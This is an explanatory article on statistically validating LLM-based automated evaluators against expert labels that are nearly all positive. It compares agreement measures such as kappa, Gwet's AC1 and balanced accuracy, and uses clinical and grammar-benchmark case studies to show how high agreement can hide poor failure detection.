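# Validating an LLM-Based Automated Evaluator When Expert Labels Are Almost All Positive

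## What is being validated, and why are expert labels so often nearly all positive?

An LLM judge, or automated evaluator, is a large language model (LLM) that assesses an AI system's outputs in place of a human expert. Developers use these evaluators on clinical summaries, feedback to students and many other kinds of text, mostly because they cost less than expert review. In medicine, expert review remains the reference standard, according to *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, but it does not scale to the volume of outputs that model development produces. The evaluator itself needs validation, so developers usually have experts label a sample of outputs, have the evaluator grade the same sample, and check how well the verdicts match. If the experts find almost nothing wrong, this comparison reveals little about whether the evaluator can detect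 bad outputs, because the sample contains so few.

An evaluator consists of a model, a prompt, a rubric (the written criteria for a good output) and a scale for the verdict. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) gives a complete example for news summaries. The prompt tells the model to act as a careful evaluator, names one dimension such as coherence or fluency, states the criterion for it, supplies the source article and the summary, and asks for a whole number from 1 to 5. A program then extracts the first valid number from the reply. Other evaluators return only "pass" or "fail", and a numerical score can be converted to the same form with a cut-off. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that even a fairly detailed rubric leaves the model to decide whether a borderline output fits the criterion.

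Validation applies to the whole bundle, including the model. The summary study ran its prompt on 17 models, which makes 17 evaluators, and a good result for one does not validate the others. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, a guide for web developers, tells teams to realign their evaluator with the experts whenever they update the underlying model.

A validation should establish that the evaluator is discriminative, meaning that it separates good outputs from bad ones. Plausible scores are not evidence of this. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several models graded the same candidate solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two of them spread their scores over the range, but Qwen3-235B-A22B scored nearly everything close to 10. Any single 9 or 10 might have looked reasonable, but the scores did little to distinguish the candidates. Consistency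 is not evidence either, because an evaluator that gives every output a 9 is perfectly consistent. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that reliability statistics depend partly on the samples scored, and that measuring how often an evaluator is right requires trusted labels.

With such labels, discrimination can be measured. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) used science and mathematics questions with checkable answers and computed the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the evaluator scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUROC can only be computed when the sample includes both correct and incorrect answers.

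### The two-by-two table

Validating an evaluator that accepts or rejects outputs starts with a table comparing the expert's labels with the evaluator's verdicts. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) reports results for an evaluator on 1,000 labelled outputs, 83 of which contained a violation. The table below shows the counts.

| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects | Total |
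|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: acceptable | *a* = 784 | *b* = 133 | 917 |
| Expert: failure | *c* = 20 | *d* = 63 | 83 |

Three rates follow from it:

- The failure detection rate is the share of true failures that the evaluator rejects: *d* / (*c* + *d*) = 63/83, or about 76%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the evaluator rejects: *b* / (*a* + *b*) = 133/917, or about 15%.
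- The failure rate is the share of all outputs that are failures: (*c* + *d*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*) = 83/1,000, or 8.3%.

The failure detection rate uses only the bottom row, and the false-alarm rate uses only the top row. Adding acceptable outputs to the sample therefore makes the estimate of the false-alarm rate more precise but doesn't improve the estimate of the failure detection rate. The failure rate describes the system under evaluation, or at least the sampled outputs, so it would be the same with any other evaluator.

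The names of these rates cause much confusion because the choice of which class to call "positive" is arbitrary. Here, acceptable is the positive class. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) follow this convention, but many others reverse it. Collot and colleagues treat a violation as positive, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) labels a failure 1, and Chrome for Developers recommends "FAIL" as the positive class, reasoning that the evaluator is a gatekeeper whose job is to catch bad outputs.

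| Work | Positive class | Name for the failure detection rate | A "false positive" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | valid | true negative rate | a failure that the evaluator accepts |
| *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* | correct | specificity | a failure that the evaluator accepts |
| Collot and colleagues | violation | sensitivity, recall, true positive rate | an acceptable output that the evaluator rejects |
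| *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* | failure | true positive rate | an acceptable output that the evaluator rejects |
| Chrome for Developers | FAIL | recall | an acceptable output that the evaluator rejects |

A reader who misses a switch in which class is called positive can draw the opposite conclusion from the same figure. Most of the evaluators that Jain and colleagues tested had a true positive rate above 96%. Because good outputs are the positive class in their study, this means that the evaluators accepted nearly all the good outputs, while their failure detection rate was typically below 25%. If failures were the positive class, the same true positive rate would describe an excellent detector of failures. Swapping the classes exchanges sensitivity and specificity without changing their values, as Collot and colleagues note, but precision becomes a different quantity.

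### Why experts reject so little

The most obvious reason labels are nearly all positive is that the generator, the model that writes the outputs, is strong. Jain and colleagues had six models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and human experts classified every piece of feedback. Between 86.5% and 95.4% of the feedback was valid, depending on the model, and about 7.5% was invalid across all six models. At that rate, a random sample of 50 contains fewer than four failures on average. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and stronger ones would presumably produce fewer failures.

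Product development also skews labels toward positive. The practitioner's guide *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* sets out a workflow in which a domain expert reviews outputs and the team fixes the errors, repeating until the expert finds none. The team builds the evaluator and tests it against the expert only after that. This is sensible engineering, but it removes the failures that would have tested the evaluator. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a milder version called "ceiling compression". As a tool for writing clinical notes improved over successive experiments, its scores clustered near the maximum, and clinicians agreed less on how to rank the notes.

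Labels can also be nearly all positive because of how the sample was selected. They may then be right about every output in the sample and still mislead about the system. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) examined 1,260 runs by clinical AI agents, a quarter of which broke at least one rule of an automatic checker. Among the 587 runs that the benchmark's own grader had accepted, the checker flagged only nine, or 1.5%. An evaluator validated on the accepted runs alone would be tested on very few errors. Developers can create the same problem by hand if they show experts their better examples or keep to familiar topics. In *ANVIL*, Noviello, Birillo and Migut (2026) ended up with a "dataset dominated by positive examples" after educators rated teaching analogies on nine chosen computing topics.

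Collecting a balanced sample on purpose is also hard. Nobody knows the true labels while assembling the outputs, and rare behaviour takes a lot of effort to find, as Collot and colleagues explain. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, lists the shortage of high-harm examples as one limit on how correct any such evaluator can be.

In all these cases the outputs really are good, but labels can also be one-sided because the labelling is at fault, most simply when the scale is generous. Gaber, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support*, asked four clinicians whether a model had matched diagnoses to the right medical specialty. The clinicians rated 81.5% of the matches "Correct". When the study also counted "Partially Correct" and "Reasonable but Suboptimal" as acceptable, the acceptable share of the same matches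 rose to 97.03%. The wider definition may well suit a tool that only makes suggestions, but it counts as acceptable most of the cases that would have shown whether an evaluator can tell a right answer from a passable one.

Raters also differ in strictness. One of the four clinicians rejected 9.15% of the matches, while the other three rejected 0.68% on average. A panel without the strict clinician would have reported almost no failures.

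A summary is normally faithful to its source only if every sentence is, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people are lenient and pass a summary when most of it is right. They looked for summaries that humans had labelled faithful but in which five language models all flagged at least one sentence. These made up between 2% and 40% of the human-approved summaries, depending on the benchmark. An annotator then checked a selection against the sources and confirmed that 61 of the 78 disputed sentences were unfaithful. That share is high partly because the selection targeted likely errors, so it does not give an error rate for human labels in general. It does show that humans can label real failures as acceptable.

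The labelling procedure may add to this. To save time, Chrome for Developers suggests having a language model write the first labels and rationales, which experts then audit and fix. Experts may accept some wrong labels this way. In a randomised experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. People favourable to automation also missed more errors than sceptics did. The participants were crowdworkers, and experts may be more careful, but they have the same incentive to click "accept".

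The remedy depends on the cause. If the outputs are good, the developers need to get failures from elsewhere, but if the labelling is at fault, the sample already contains some failures and relabelling can recover them. The developers cannot tell which cause applies from the percentage of positive labels alone.

One-sided labels can also affect the evaluator itself, because developers often paste a few labelled outputs into its prompt as examples. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the graded answers fixed and varied only the balance of "yes" and "no" among such examples. When most examples were "yes", the evaluator's acceptance rate rose 29.5 percentage points above the human consensus on one set of questions about videos and 19.5 points on another. An equally large majority of "no" examples had no comparable effect. A team that draws its examples at random from a nearly all-positive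 set risks building an evaluator that accepts too much, and testing it on the same set will not reveal the problem.

### The empty row

Suppose that experts review 50 outputs and reject none, and that the evaluator rejects two.

| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: acceptable | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Expert: failure | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The false-alarm rate is 2/50, or 4%. The failure detection rate is 0/0, which is undefined. A program that accepted every output without reading it would do better on this table, with no false alarms and full agreement with the experts.

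When *c* and *d* are both zero, any estimate of the failure detection rate *q* comes from an assumption, whatever statistical technique is used. The probability of the results in the bottom row is proportional to *q*<sup>*d*</sup>(1 − *q*)<sup>*c*</sup>, which in this case equals 1 for every *q* strictly between 0 and 1. The data therefore fit an evaluator that catches 1% of failures exactly as well as one that catches 99%. The common correction of adding one half to every cell gives an estimate of 50% for every evaluator.

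Such tables occur in practice. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), a study of a system that writes case reports about rare diseases, compared an LLM judge with clinicians in 30 paired assessments. On hallucination, where any invented content counted as a failure, the judge and the clinicians passed all 30. Exact agreement was therefore 1.00, and the study correctly lists the chance-corrected agreement coefficients as undefined. It then says that the overall alignment supports using the judge for large-scale comparison. The 30 agreements on hallucination don't support that conclusion, because the clinicians found no hallucinations that the judge could have missed.

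A sample with no failures does not mean that the system never fails. If 2% of outputs are failures, a random sample of 50 contains none about 36% of the time (0.98<sup>50</sup>).

The missing failures can come from three sources. A natural failure is one that the system produced in ordinary use, such as an unmodified run in which a clinical agent correctly placed no order but never retrieved the laboratory result needed to justify that decision. An elicited failure is a real model error that testers made more likely, perhaps by using a weaker model or a harder input; *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) used answers in which experimenters had induced a model to adopt a false claim. A controlled negative example is an output that someone deliberately made or altered to be unacceptable in a known way. For example, *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* included 38 runs in which a laboratory check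 was intentionally skipped, and the benchmark's own grader accepted all of them.

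## What does agreement with experts show when almost every label is positive?

The failure detection rate can be computed if the labelled sample contains at least one failure, but many validation studies summarise the evaluator's performance with a single measure of overall agreement with the experts. When almost every label is positive, several of these measures can be higher for an evaluator that never rejects anything than for one that catches most failures.

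Suppose experts label 100 outputs and reject five. Evaluator A accepts everything. Evaluator B rejects four of the five failures, but also rejects five outputs that the experts accepted.

| | *a*: acceptable, accepted | *b*: acceptable, rejected | *c*: failure, accepted | *d*: failure, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 95 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Evaluator B | 90 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Evaluator A is useless because it gives every output the same verdict. A person who checks the nine outputs that Evaluator B rejected will find four of the five failures. The next table shows the common measures for both evaluators. Here *n* is the number of outputs, *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement (*a* + *d*)/*n*, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, which kappa and AC1 estimate differently.

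| Measure | Formula | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (*a* + *d*)/*n* | 0.950 | 0.940 |
| F1, acceptable as positive | 2*a*/(2*a* + *b* + *c*) | 0.974 | 0.968 |
| F1, failure as positive | 2*d*/(2*d* + *b* + *c*) | 0 | 0.571 |
| Cohen's kappa | (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>)/(1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>), with *p*<sub>e</sub> = [(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*) + (*c* + *d*)(*b* + *d*)]/*n*² | 0 | 0.542 |
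| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − (2*n* − 1)(*b* + *c*)/[(2*a* + *b* + *c*)(2*d* + *b* + *c*)] | −0.021 | 0.541 |
| Gwet's AC1 | (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>)/(1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>), with *p*<sub>e</sub> = 2π(1 − π) and π = (2*a* + *b* + *c*)/2*n* | 0.947 | 0.931 |
| Balanced accuracy | ½[*a*/(*a* + *b*) + *d*/(*c* + *d*)] | 0.500 | 0.874 |
| Youden's J | *d*/(*c* + *d*) − *b*/(*a* + *b*) | 0 | 0.747 |

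Accuracy, AC1 and one version of F1 are higher for the useless evaluator.

### Accuracy and F1

Accuracy is the share of outputs on which the evaluator and the expert agree. It is also the average of the evaluator's success rates on each class, weighted by each class's share of the sample. At a failure rate of 5%, acceptable outputs carry 95% of the weight, so a one-point increase in the false-alarm rate cancels a 19-point gain in the failure detection rate. Evaluator B catches four failures that A misses but raises five false alarms, so its accuracy is one point lower.

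F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of outputs labeled positive that are truly positive, and recall is the share of truly positive outputs that are labeled positive. F1 ignores true negatives, which Collot and colleagues call a fatal flaw in a metric for choosing evaluators. When acceptable is the positive class, the true negatives are the failures that the evaluator caught, so the four failures B caught raise its F1 only by reducing *c*.

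With failure as the positive class, F1 ranks the two evaluators correctly, but it still changes with the failure rate because precision does. If half the sample were failures and B kept the same detection and false-alarm rates, its F1 would be 0.86 instead of 0.57. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, also changes with the failure rate. Readers also learn little from an F1 of 0.97 unless they are told which class is positive.

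### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Two raters who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time even if their verdicts are unrelated. Chance-corrected measures try to subtract this chance agreement. Cohen's kappa (1960) is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by the largest value that difference could take.

Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label. The experts accept 95% of outputs and Evaluator A accepts 100%, so two raters labeling independently at those rates would agree on 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 95% of outputs. A's observed agreement is also 95%, so its kappa is 0. For Evaluator B, chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.91 + 0.05 × 0.09 = 86.9%. Its observed agreement of 94% is a little over half of the way from 86.9% to 100%, so its kappa is about 0.54. Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives a textbook example with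 the same result as A's. An observer who always answers "No" agrees 80% of the time with a colleague who answers "No" to 80 of 100 questions, and kappa is 0.

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines Krippendorff's alpha as 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub>/*D*<sub>e</sub>, where *D*<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha pools all raters' labels before estimating chance disagreement, and it can handle more than two raters, missing labels and graded scales. Evaluator A and the experts together give 200 labels, including five rejections. Pairing those labels at random would produce about 4.9 disagreements, and the sample has five, so alpha is just below zero. With two raters and two categories, alpha and kappa are usually close, as they are here.

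Both measures correctly show that A is worthless. The complaint against them is that they can also be low for a good evaluator.

### The kappa paradox and Gwet's AC1

Feinstein and Cicchetti described the problem in 1990: two raters can agree on almost everything and still have a kappa near zero if one category is rare. Researchers call this the kappa paradox. Consider an evaluator that gives the right verdict with probability *s* on both classes, compared with experts who are always right. If *x* is the failure rate, kappa is then

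κ = (2*s* − 1)*x*(1 − *x*) / [(2*s* − 1)*x*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *s*)/2].

The term *x*(1 − *x*) shrinks as failures become rare, and kappa shrinks with it unless the evaluator is perfect. The next table shows the effect for an evaluator that labels 90% of each class correctly. The last column gives AC1 for an evaluator that accepts everything, whose kappa is 0 at every failure rate.

| Failure rate | Kappa, right 90% of the time | AC1, right 90% of the time | AC1, accepts everything |
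|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

A kappa of 0.14 may therefore come from a fairly good evaluator tested on a sample with very few failures. Bland concludes that a kappa is specific to the population it came from, and warns that a sample with extra cases from the rare category will give a higher kappa than the population would. Readers cannot directly compare kappas from validation studies with different failure rates.

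AC1 is the most popular remedy. Gwet (2008) proposed it in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* for raters in fields such as psychiatry. In Gwet's main example, two raters both label 118 of 125 cases positive and disagree on the other seven, so they never agree on a negative. Observed agreement is 94.4%, but Scott's pi, a statistic similar to kappa, is −0.03. Gwet found this unreasonable because raters who agree this often should count as highly reliable.

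The derivation of AC1 assumes that a rater either knows the right category or guesses by tossing a fair coin. Chance agreement happens only when at least one rater guesses, and the two then agree with probability ½. The share of cases with a guess is unknown, so Gwet approximates it by 4π(1 − π), where π is the average share of positive labels, on the reasoning that guessing would pull the labels towards an even split, so one-sided labels suggest little guessing. Multiplying by ½ gives the chance term, *p*<sub>e</sub> = 2π(1 − π). With two categories this can never exceed 0.5, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes, whereas kappa's chance term can approach 1.

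An evaluator that accepts everything does not fit this model, because it neither knows the right category nor guesses at random. The AC1 formula counts its one-sided verdicts as certainty. For Evaluator A, the formula implies that a rater guessed on fewer than 10% of the outputs, so it subtracts less than 5 percentage points for chance agreement. As the labels become more one-sided, AC1 gets closer to plain accuracy and, like accuracy, less sensitive to missed failures.

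Gwet's example can be read as a validation study in which one rater is the expert and the other is the evaluator. The expert rejected five cases. The evaluator accepted all five and rejected two that the expert accepted. AC1 for this table is 0.94, while kappa is near zero. The low kappa seemed paradoxical for two raters of equal standing, but it is right here because the evaluator caught none of the failures.

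Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, make the general objection that AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. Its chance-agreement term, 2π(1 − π), is the probability that two unrelated raters, each giving a share π of positive labels, would disagree. For a fixed level of agreement, AC1 therefore rises as the labels become more one-sided, while kappa falls. In their starkest example, two raters each call 90% of cases positive but never reject the same one. They agree on 80% of cases, the lowest possible figure at those rates, which gives a kappa of −0.11 and an AC1 of 0.76.

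Gwet also argued that AC1 is a less biased estimate of "true" reliability than kappa. Vach and Gerke reply that the true value in that comparison comes from the same coin-tossing model as AC1, so AC1 is naturally closer to it. They leave open whether AC1 has some separate use. It may be useful for measuring how consistently two experts of equal standing label the same outputs. But validating an evaluator means testing whether it detects failures, and AC1 can rise as detection gets worse.

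This can happen even when accuracy is fixed. For example, two more evaluators could each disagree with the experts on six of the 100 outputs, giving both an accuracy of 0.94. The first misses all five failures and raises one false alarm, while the second catches all five and raises six false alarms. Kappa is −0.02 for the first and 0.60 for the second, but AC1 is slightly higher for the first, at 0.936 compared with 0.930.

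Verbal labels make the problem worse. In 1977, Landis and Koch published a widely used scale for kappa, on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement and anything higher is "almost perfect". If the scale is applied to AC1, Evaluator A's agreement with the experts is "almost perfect". Vach and Gerke say that researchers should not use the scale for AC1, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same advice.

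Researchers who evaluate language models nonetheless choose AC1 because kappa collapses when labels are one-sided. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) compared human and LLM judgements of whether documents answered a search query. In the clusters of data with the most one-sided labels, kappa fell towards zero while AC1 still varied, which the paper treats as a reason to prefer AC1. But in such clusters AC1 nearly equals raw agreement, so its variation is little evidence of whether the model found the rare category.

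*Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) handles the issue better. The models it evaluates decide which published studies belong in a literature review, and few do. The paper uses AC1 for agreement but separately reports "lost evidence", the number and percentage of relevant studies that the model wrongly excluded. It notes that two models with similar F1 scores can differ greatly in lost evidence.

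Another practice is to report raw agreement beside chance-corrected coefficients, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does for several safety judges. This helps separate real inconsistency between judges from the effect of skewed labels, but it can't validate an evaluator against experts. High raw agreement with a kappa near zero is consistent with both a decent evaluator tested on very few failures and an evaluator that accepts everything. Only the counts in the bottom row of the table can distinguish the two.

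### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

Collot and colleagues argue that agreement coefficients are the wrong measure when one set of labels is accepted as the truth. These coefficients measure how consistently two raters label the same items, but developers in this case want to know how often the evaluator is right, and a correction for chance is irrelevant. Collot and colleagues recommend Youden's J, which W. J. Youden introduced for diagnostic tests in 1950, or balanced accuracy, which gives the same information on a more familiar scale.

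J is the failure detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for any evaluator that rejects good and bad outputs at the same rate, including one that accepts everything. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so both measures rank evaluators in the same order. Neither depends on the sample's failure rate or on which class is positive. On a sample with equal numbers of failures and acceptable outputs, balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy.

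The case for J comes from what developers do with an evaluator, which is often to compare systems. Let *x* be a system's true failure rate, *q* the evaluator's failure detection rate and *f* its false-alarm rate. The share of the system's outputs that the evaluator rejects is

*y* = *qx* + *f*(1 − *x*) = *f* + (*q* − *f*)*x*.

If two systems differ in their true failure rates by Δ*x*, their rejection rates differ by Δ*y* = (*q* − *f*)Δ*x* = JΔ*x*, so the evaluator shrinks every true difference by the factor J. If Evaluator B grades one system that fails 5% of the time and another that fails 10% of the time, it rejects 9.0% and 12.7% of their outputs on average, and the true gap of 5 points becomes a measured gap of 3.7. Evaluator A rejects nothing from either system, so it measures no gap. Evaluator B's rejection rates are also higher than the true failure rates, but correcting them is a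 separate problem.

The first example of a two-by-two table used counts from Collot and colleagues, with 83 violations in 1,000 outputs. The evaluator in that example was one of two candidates, and the other was more lenient. Kappa and AC1 in the table below are calculated from the published counts.

| | Stricter judge | More lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught, of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms, of 917 | 133 | 69 |
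| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| F1, failure as positive | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Only J and balanced accuracy are higher for the stricter judge. Even kappa, which gave the right result for Evaluator A, is higher for the judge that misses 43% of the violations.

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 scenarios. Each had three judges, with detection and false-alarm rates drawn at random between 0 and 1, and five AI systems, with violation rates drawn between 1% and 50%. For each measure, they picked the judge that scored highest on a labelled sample and checked whether that judge ranked the systems best. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. When violations made up only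 0.5% to 5% of the labelled sample, the loss from choosing by accuracy was more than twice as large as on balanced samples, while the loss from choosing by balanced accuracy rose only slightly.

These results support using balanced accuracy rather than accuracy, but the simulation was a favourable setting. The judges' rates were drawn at random, so half of the judges were worse than chance, and real candidate judges are likely to be more alike. The simulated systems also broke the rules about a quarter of the time on average, far more often than systems whose outputs experts almost always accept.

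The rarity of failures matters because J measures how much a judge shrinks the difference between two systems' failure rates, but not the noise around that difference, and false alarms add noise. In another example from Collot and colleagues, with violations in 20% of outputs, one judge catches 25% of violations with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, and the other catches 20% with no false alarms. Their J values are 0.225 and 0.20, so Collot and colleagues call the first judge better. But by the usual formula for sampling error, the first judge needs more than twice as many graded outputs as the second to distinguish a system that fails 5% of the time from one that fails 10% of the time with the same confidence. A small advantage in J is therefore a weak reason to choose an evaluator for a system that rarely fails.

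Balanced accuracy also counts a missed failure more heavily than a false alarm when failures are rare. It gives each class half of the weight, however many outputs the class contains, so with 917 acceptable outputs and 83 failures, one caught failure offsets about 11 false alarms. The stricter judge catches 16 more failures and raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra catch, so its balanced accuracy is higher. Its plain accuracy is lower, because that measure counts a miss and a false alarm equally. Which judge is better depends on the use. A hospital screening for dangerous errors would probably accept four more false alarms for each extra catch, but a team whose experts must review every rejection by hand may not.

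Balanced accuracy is also a noisy estimate, because it is about as uncertain as the rate for the rarer class. If Evaluator B had caught one fewer failure, its accuracy would have dropped by one point, from 0.94 to 0.93, but its balanced accuracy by ten, from 0.87 to 0.77. With only five failures, a confidence interval around the 0.87 would be wide. For the earlier sample of 50 outputs with no failures, balanced accuracy and J are undefined, although accuracy and AC1 are both 0.96 and kappa is 0.

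The argument for J also depends on the evaluator's error rates staying the same across systems. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail, for instance when a model judges outputs from its own family more leniently. An evaluator with a high J can then rank two systems in the wrong order. Collot and colleagues recommend inspecting the full table and the error rate for each class alongside any single score.

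### Harmful errors in letters to cancer patients

Agreement and error detection also diverge in real validation studies. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, published in November 2026, tested six open-weight models as judges of German clinical documents. One task used letters that explain in plain language the recommendations of a molecular tumour board, a panel that plans cancer treatment from genetic findings. A language model wrote the letters, and two oncologists independently checked 710 segments for errors. A segment counted as a failure if either oncologist marked a major or critical error in it. The judges then had to flag the segments with errors, under several prompts.

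AC1 was chosen over kappa because AC1 is robust to rare labels. On this task the judges' AC1 ranged from 0.52 to 0.88, with a median of about 0.84, while agreement between the oncologists was 0.89. The median is "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale, which the audit applies to Gwet's coefficients. The judges' failure detection rate, or recall of the harmful errors, ranged from 0.13 to 0.90.

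Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, with a prompt that spelled out the rules given to human annotators, had the highest recall (0.90) but the lowest AC1 (0.517), which the authors attribute to false alarms. A version of the same model that reasons before answering had higher precision with the same prompt, but its recall was only 0.62. medgemma-27b-it, a model with extra medical training, caught 13% of the errors with the rules prompt. Even if it had raised no false alarms, its balanced accuracy could not have exceeded 0.57.

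The width of the confidence intervals on recall suggests that there were about 80 to 90 flagged segments. If so, a program that passed every segment without reading it would have had an AC1 of about 0.86 or 0.87, higher than the median judge. The same estimate implies that the Qwen judge with the best recall rejected roughly a third of the sound segments. Checking that many false alarms would be a heavy burden for a reviewer, and a hospital might reasonably decide against it. But a hospital that chose its judge by AC1 would reject the judge that caught the most errors without weighing its recall against the extra review work.

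### Faulty labels in a grammar benchmark

In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) asked whether LLMs could replace human judges in finding doubtful labels in minimal-pair benchmarks. These benchmarks test a language model's grasp of grammar using pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, with a label saying which sentence is acceptable. Tang and Qu had many human judgements of every item, which is unusual.

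About 20 crowdworkers judged each of 348 sentence pairs from the English benchmark BLiMP. In 19 pairs, or 5.5%, at most half of the crowdworkers preferred the sentence labelled acceptable. In one of these pairs, "James is pleasant to flee from" is labelled acceptable and "James is apt to flee from" is labelled unacceptable. These 19 pairs are the failures that a validator should flag.

Three LLMs chose the more natural sentence in each pair. Tang and Qu scored both the LLMs and panels of one, three and five humans against the remaining human judges.

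| Validator | Agreement with the human majority | Share of unsupported labels found |
|---|---|---|
| One human | 0.869 | 0.47 |
| Three humans | 0.919 | 0.46 |
| Five humans | 0.934 | 0.44 |
| Three LLMs, each alone | 0.937 to 0.953 | 0.09 to 0.20 |

Each LLM did slightly better than five humans on agreement but less than half as well as one human on detection. The LLMs nearly always endorsed the benchmark's label, and since that label was usually right, they nearly always agreed with the majority. A program that endorsed every label would have agreed with the majority on about 94.5% of the pairs (329 of 348), which is in the middle of the LLMs' range.

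How many unsupported labels the LLMs found depended on the question they were asked. When they rated each sentence separately from 1 to 5, they found 38% to 52% of the unsupported labels, but they also flagged many pairs that people accepted. Tang and Qu also showed them the label and asked whether most native speakers would agree with it. The LLMs then found 28% to 40%, again with more false alarms, and their F1 was about the same as a single human's or lower. The gap between LLMs and humans was also narrower on a Quebec French benchmark, where 112 of 1,693 pairs were unsupported. LLMs choosing between sentences found 38% to 46% of these, and one human found 50%. LLM validators therefore do not always combine high agreement with poor detection, and agreement alone would not have shown where they did.

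The main LLM validator tended to reject valid pairs that other language models also got wrong. Tang and Qu tested ten smaller language models on pairs whose labels humans supported. The models' accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower on the pairs the validator had flagged than on those it had accepted. A Dutch benchmark showed a similar gap of 13.4 points. Deleting every flagged pair raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number at random, so using the validator as a filter made the benchmark easier for the models under test. No measure computed from the two-by-two table can detect this pattern, because the table counts errors without recording which outputs they fall on.

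An unsupported label may still be correct, since speakers of different dialects may judge a sentence differently. The English comparison also includes very few failures. In the test planned in advance, the best LLM validator's F1 was 0.077 below that of three humans, but the 95% interval ran from 0.304 below to 0.150 above. Tang and Qu advise benchmark builders to report recall on the pairs that humans reject and not to treat agreement as validation, though with only 19 such pairs, that recall is also uncertain.

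## How many failures does a validation need?

The precision of an estimated failure detection rate depends on the number of failures in the sample, not on the total number of labels. In the example from Collot and colleagues, experts labelled 1,000 outputs and the stricter judge caught 63 of the 83 failures, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 85% for its failure detection rate. The same judge rejected 133 of the 917 acceptable outputs, so the interval for its false-alarm rate is narrower, from 12% to 17%. Evaluator B caught four of only five failures, and the interval for its detection rate is much wider, from 28% to 99%.

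### The exact interval

These are exact intervals, also called Clopper–Pearson intervals. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, defines the interval as the values that a binomial test would not reject. If an evaluator catches *x* of *n* failures, the lower limit is the detection rate that would give a 2.5% chance of catching *x* or more, and the upper limit is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of catching *x* or fewer.

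Software usually has to find these limits numerically, but the lower limit is simple when the evaluator catches everything. An evaluator with detection rate *q* catches all *n* failures with probability *q*<sup>*n*</sup>, so the lower limit solves *q*<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.025:

*q*<sub>L</sub> = 0.025<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

For three failures, the limit is 29%. An evaluator that detects only 29% of failures would catch three out of three about one time in 40. The next table gives the limit for other numbers of failures, and the average number of expert labels needed to find that many in a random sample.

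| Failures, all caught | Lower 95% limit | Labels at a 5% failure rate | Labels at a 1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 20 | 100 |
| 3 | 29% | 60 | 300 |
| 5 | 48% | 100 | 500 |
| 12 | 74% | 240 | 1,200 |
| 20 | 83% | 400 | 2,000 |
| 36 | 90% | 720 | 3,600 |
| 72 | 95% | 1,440 | 7,200 |

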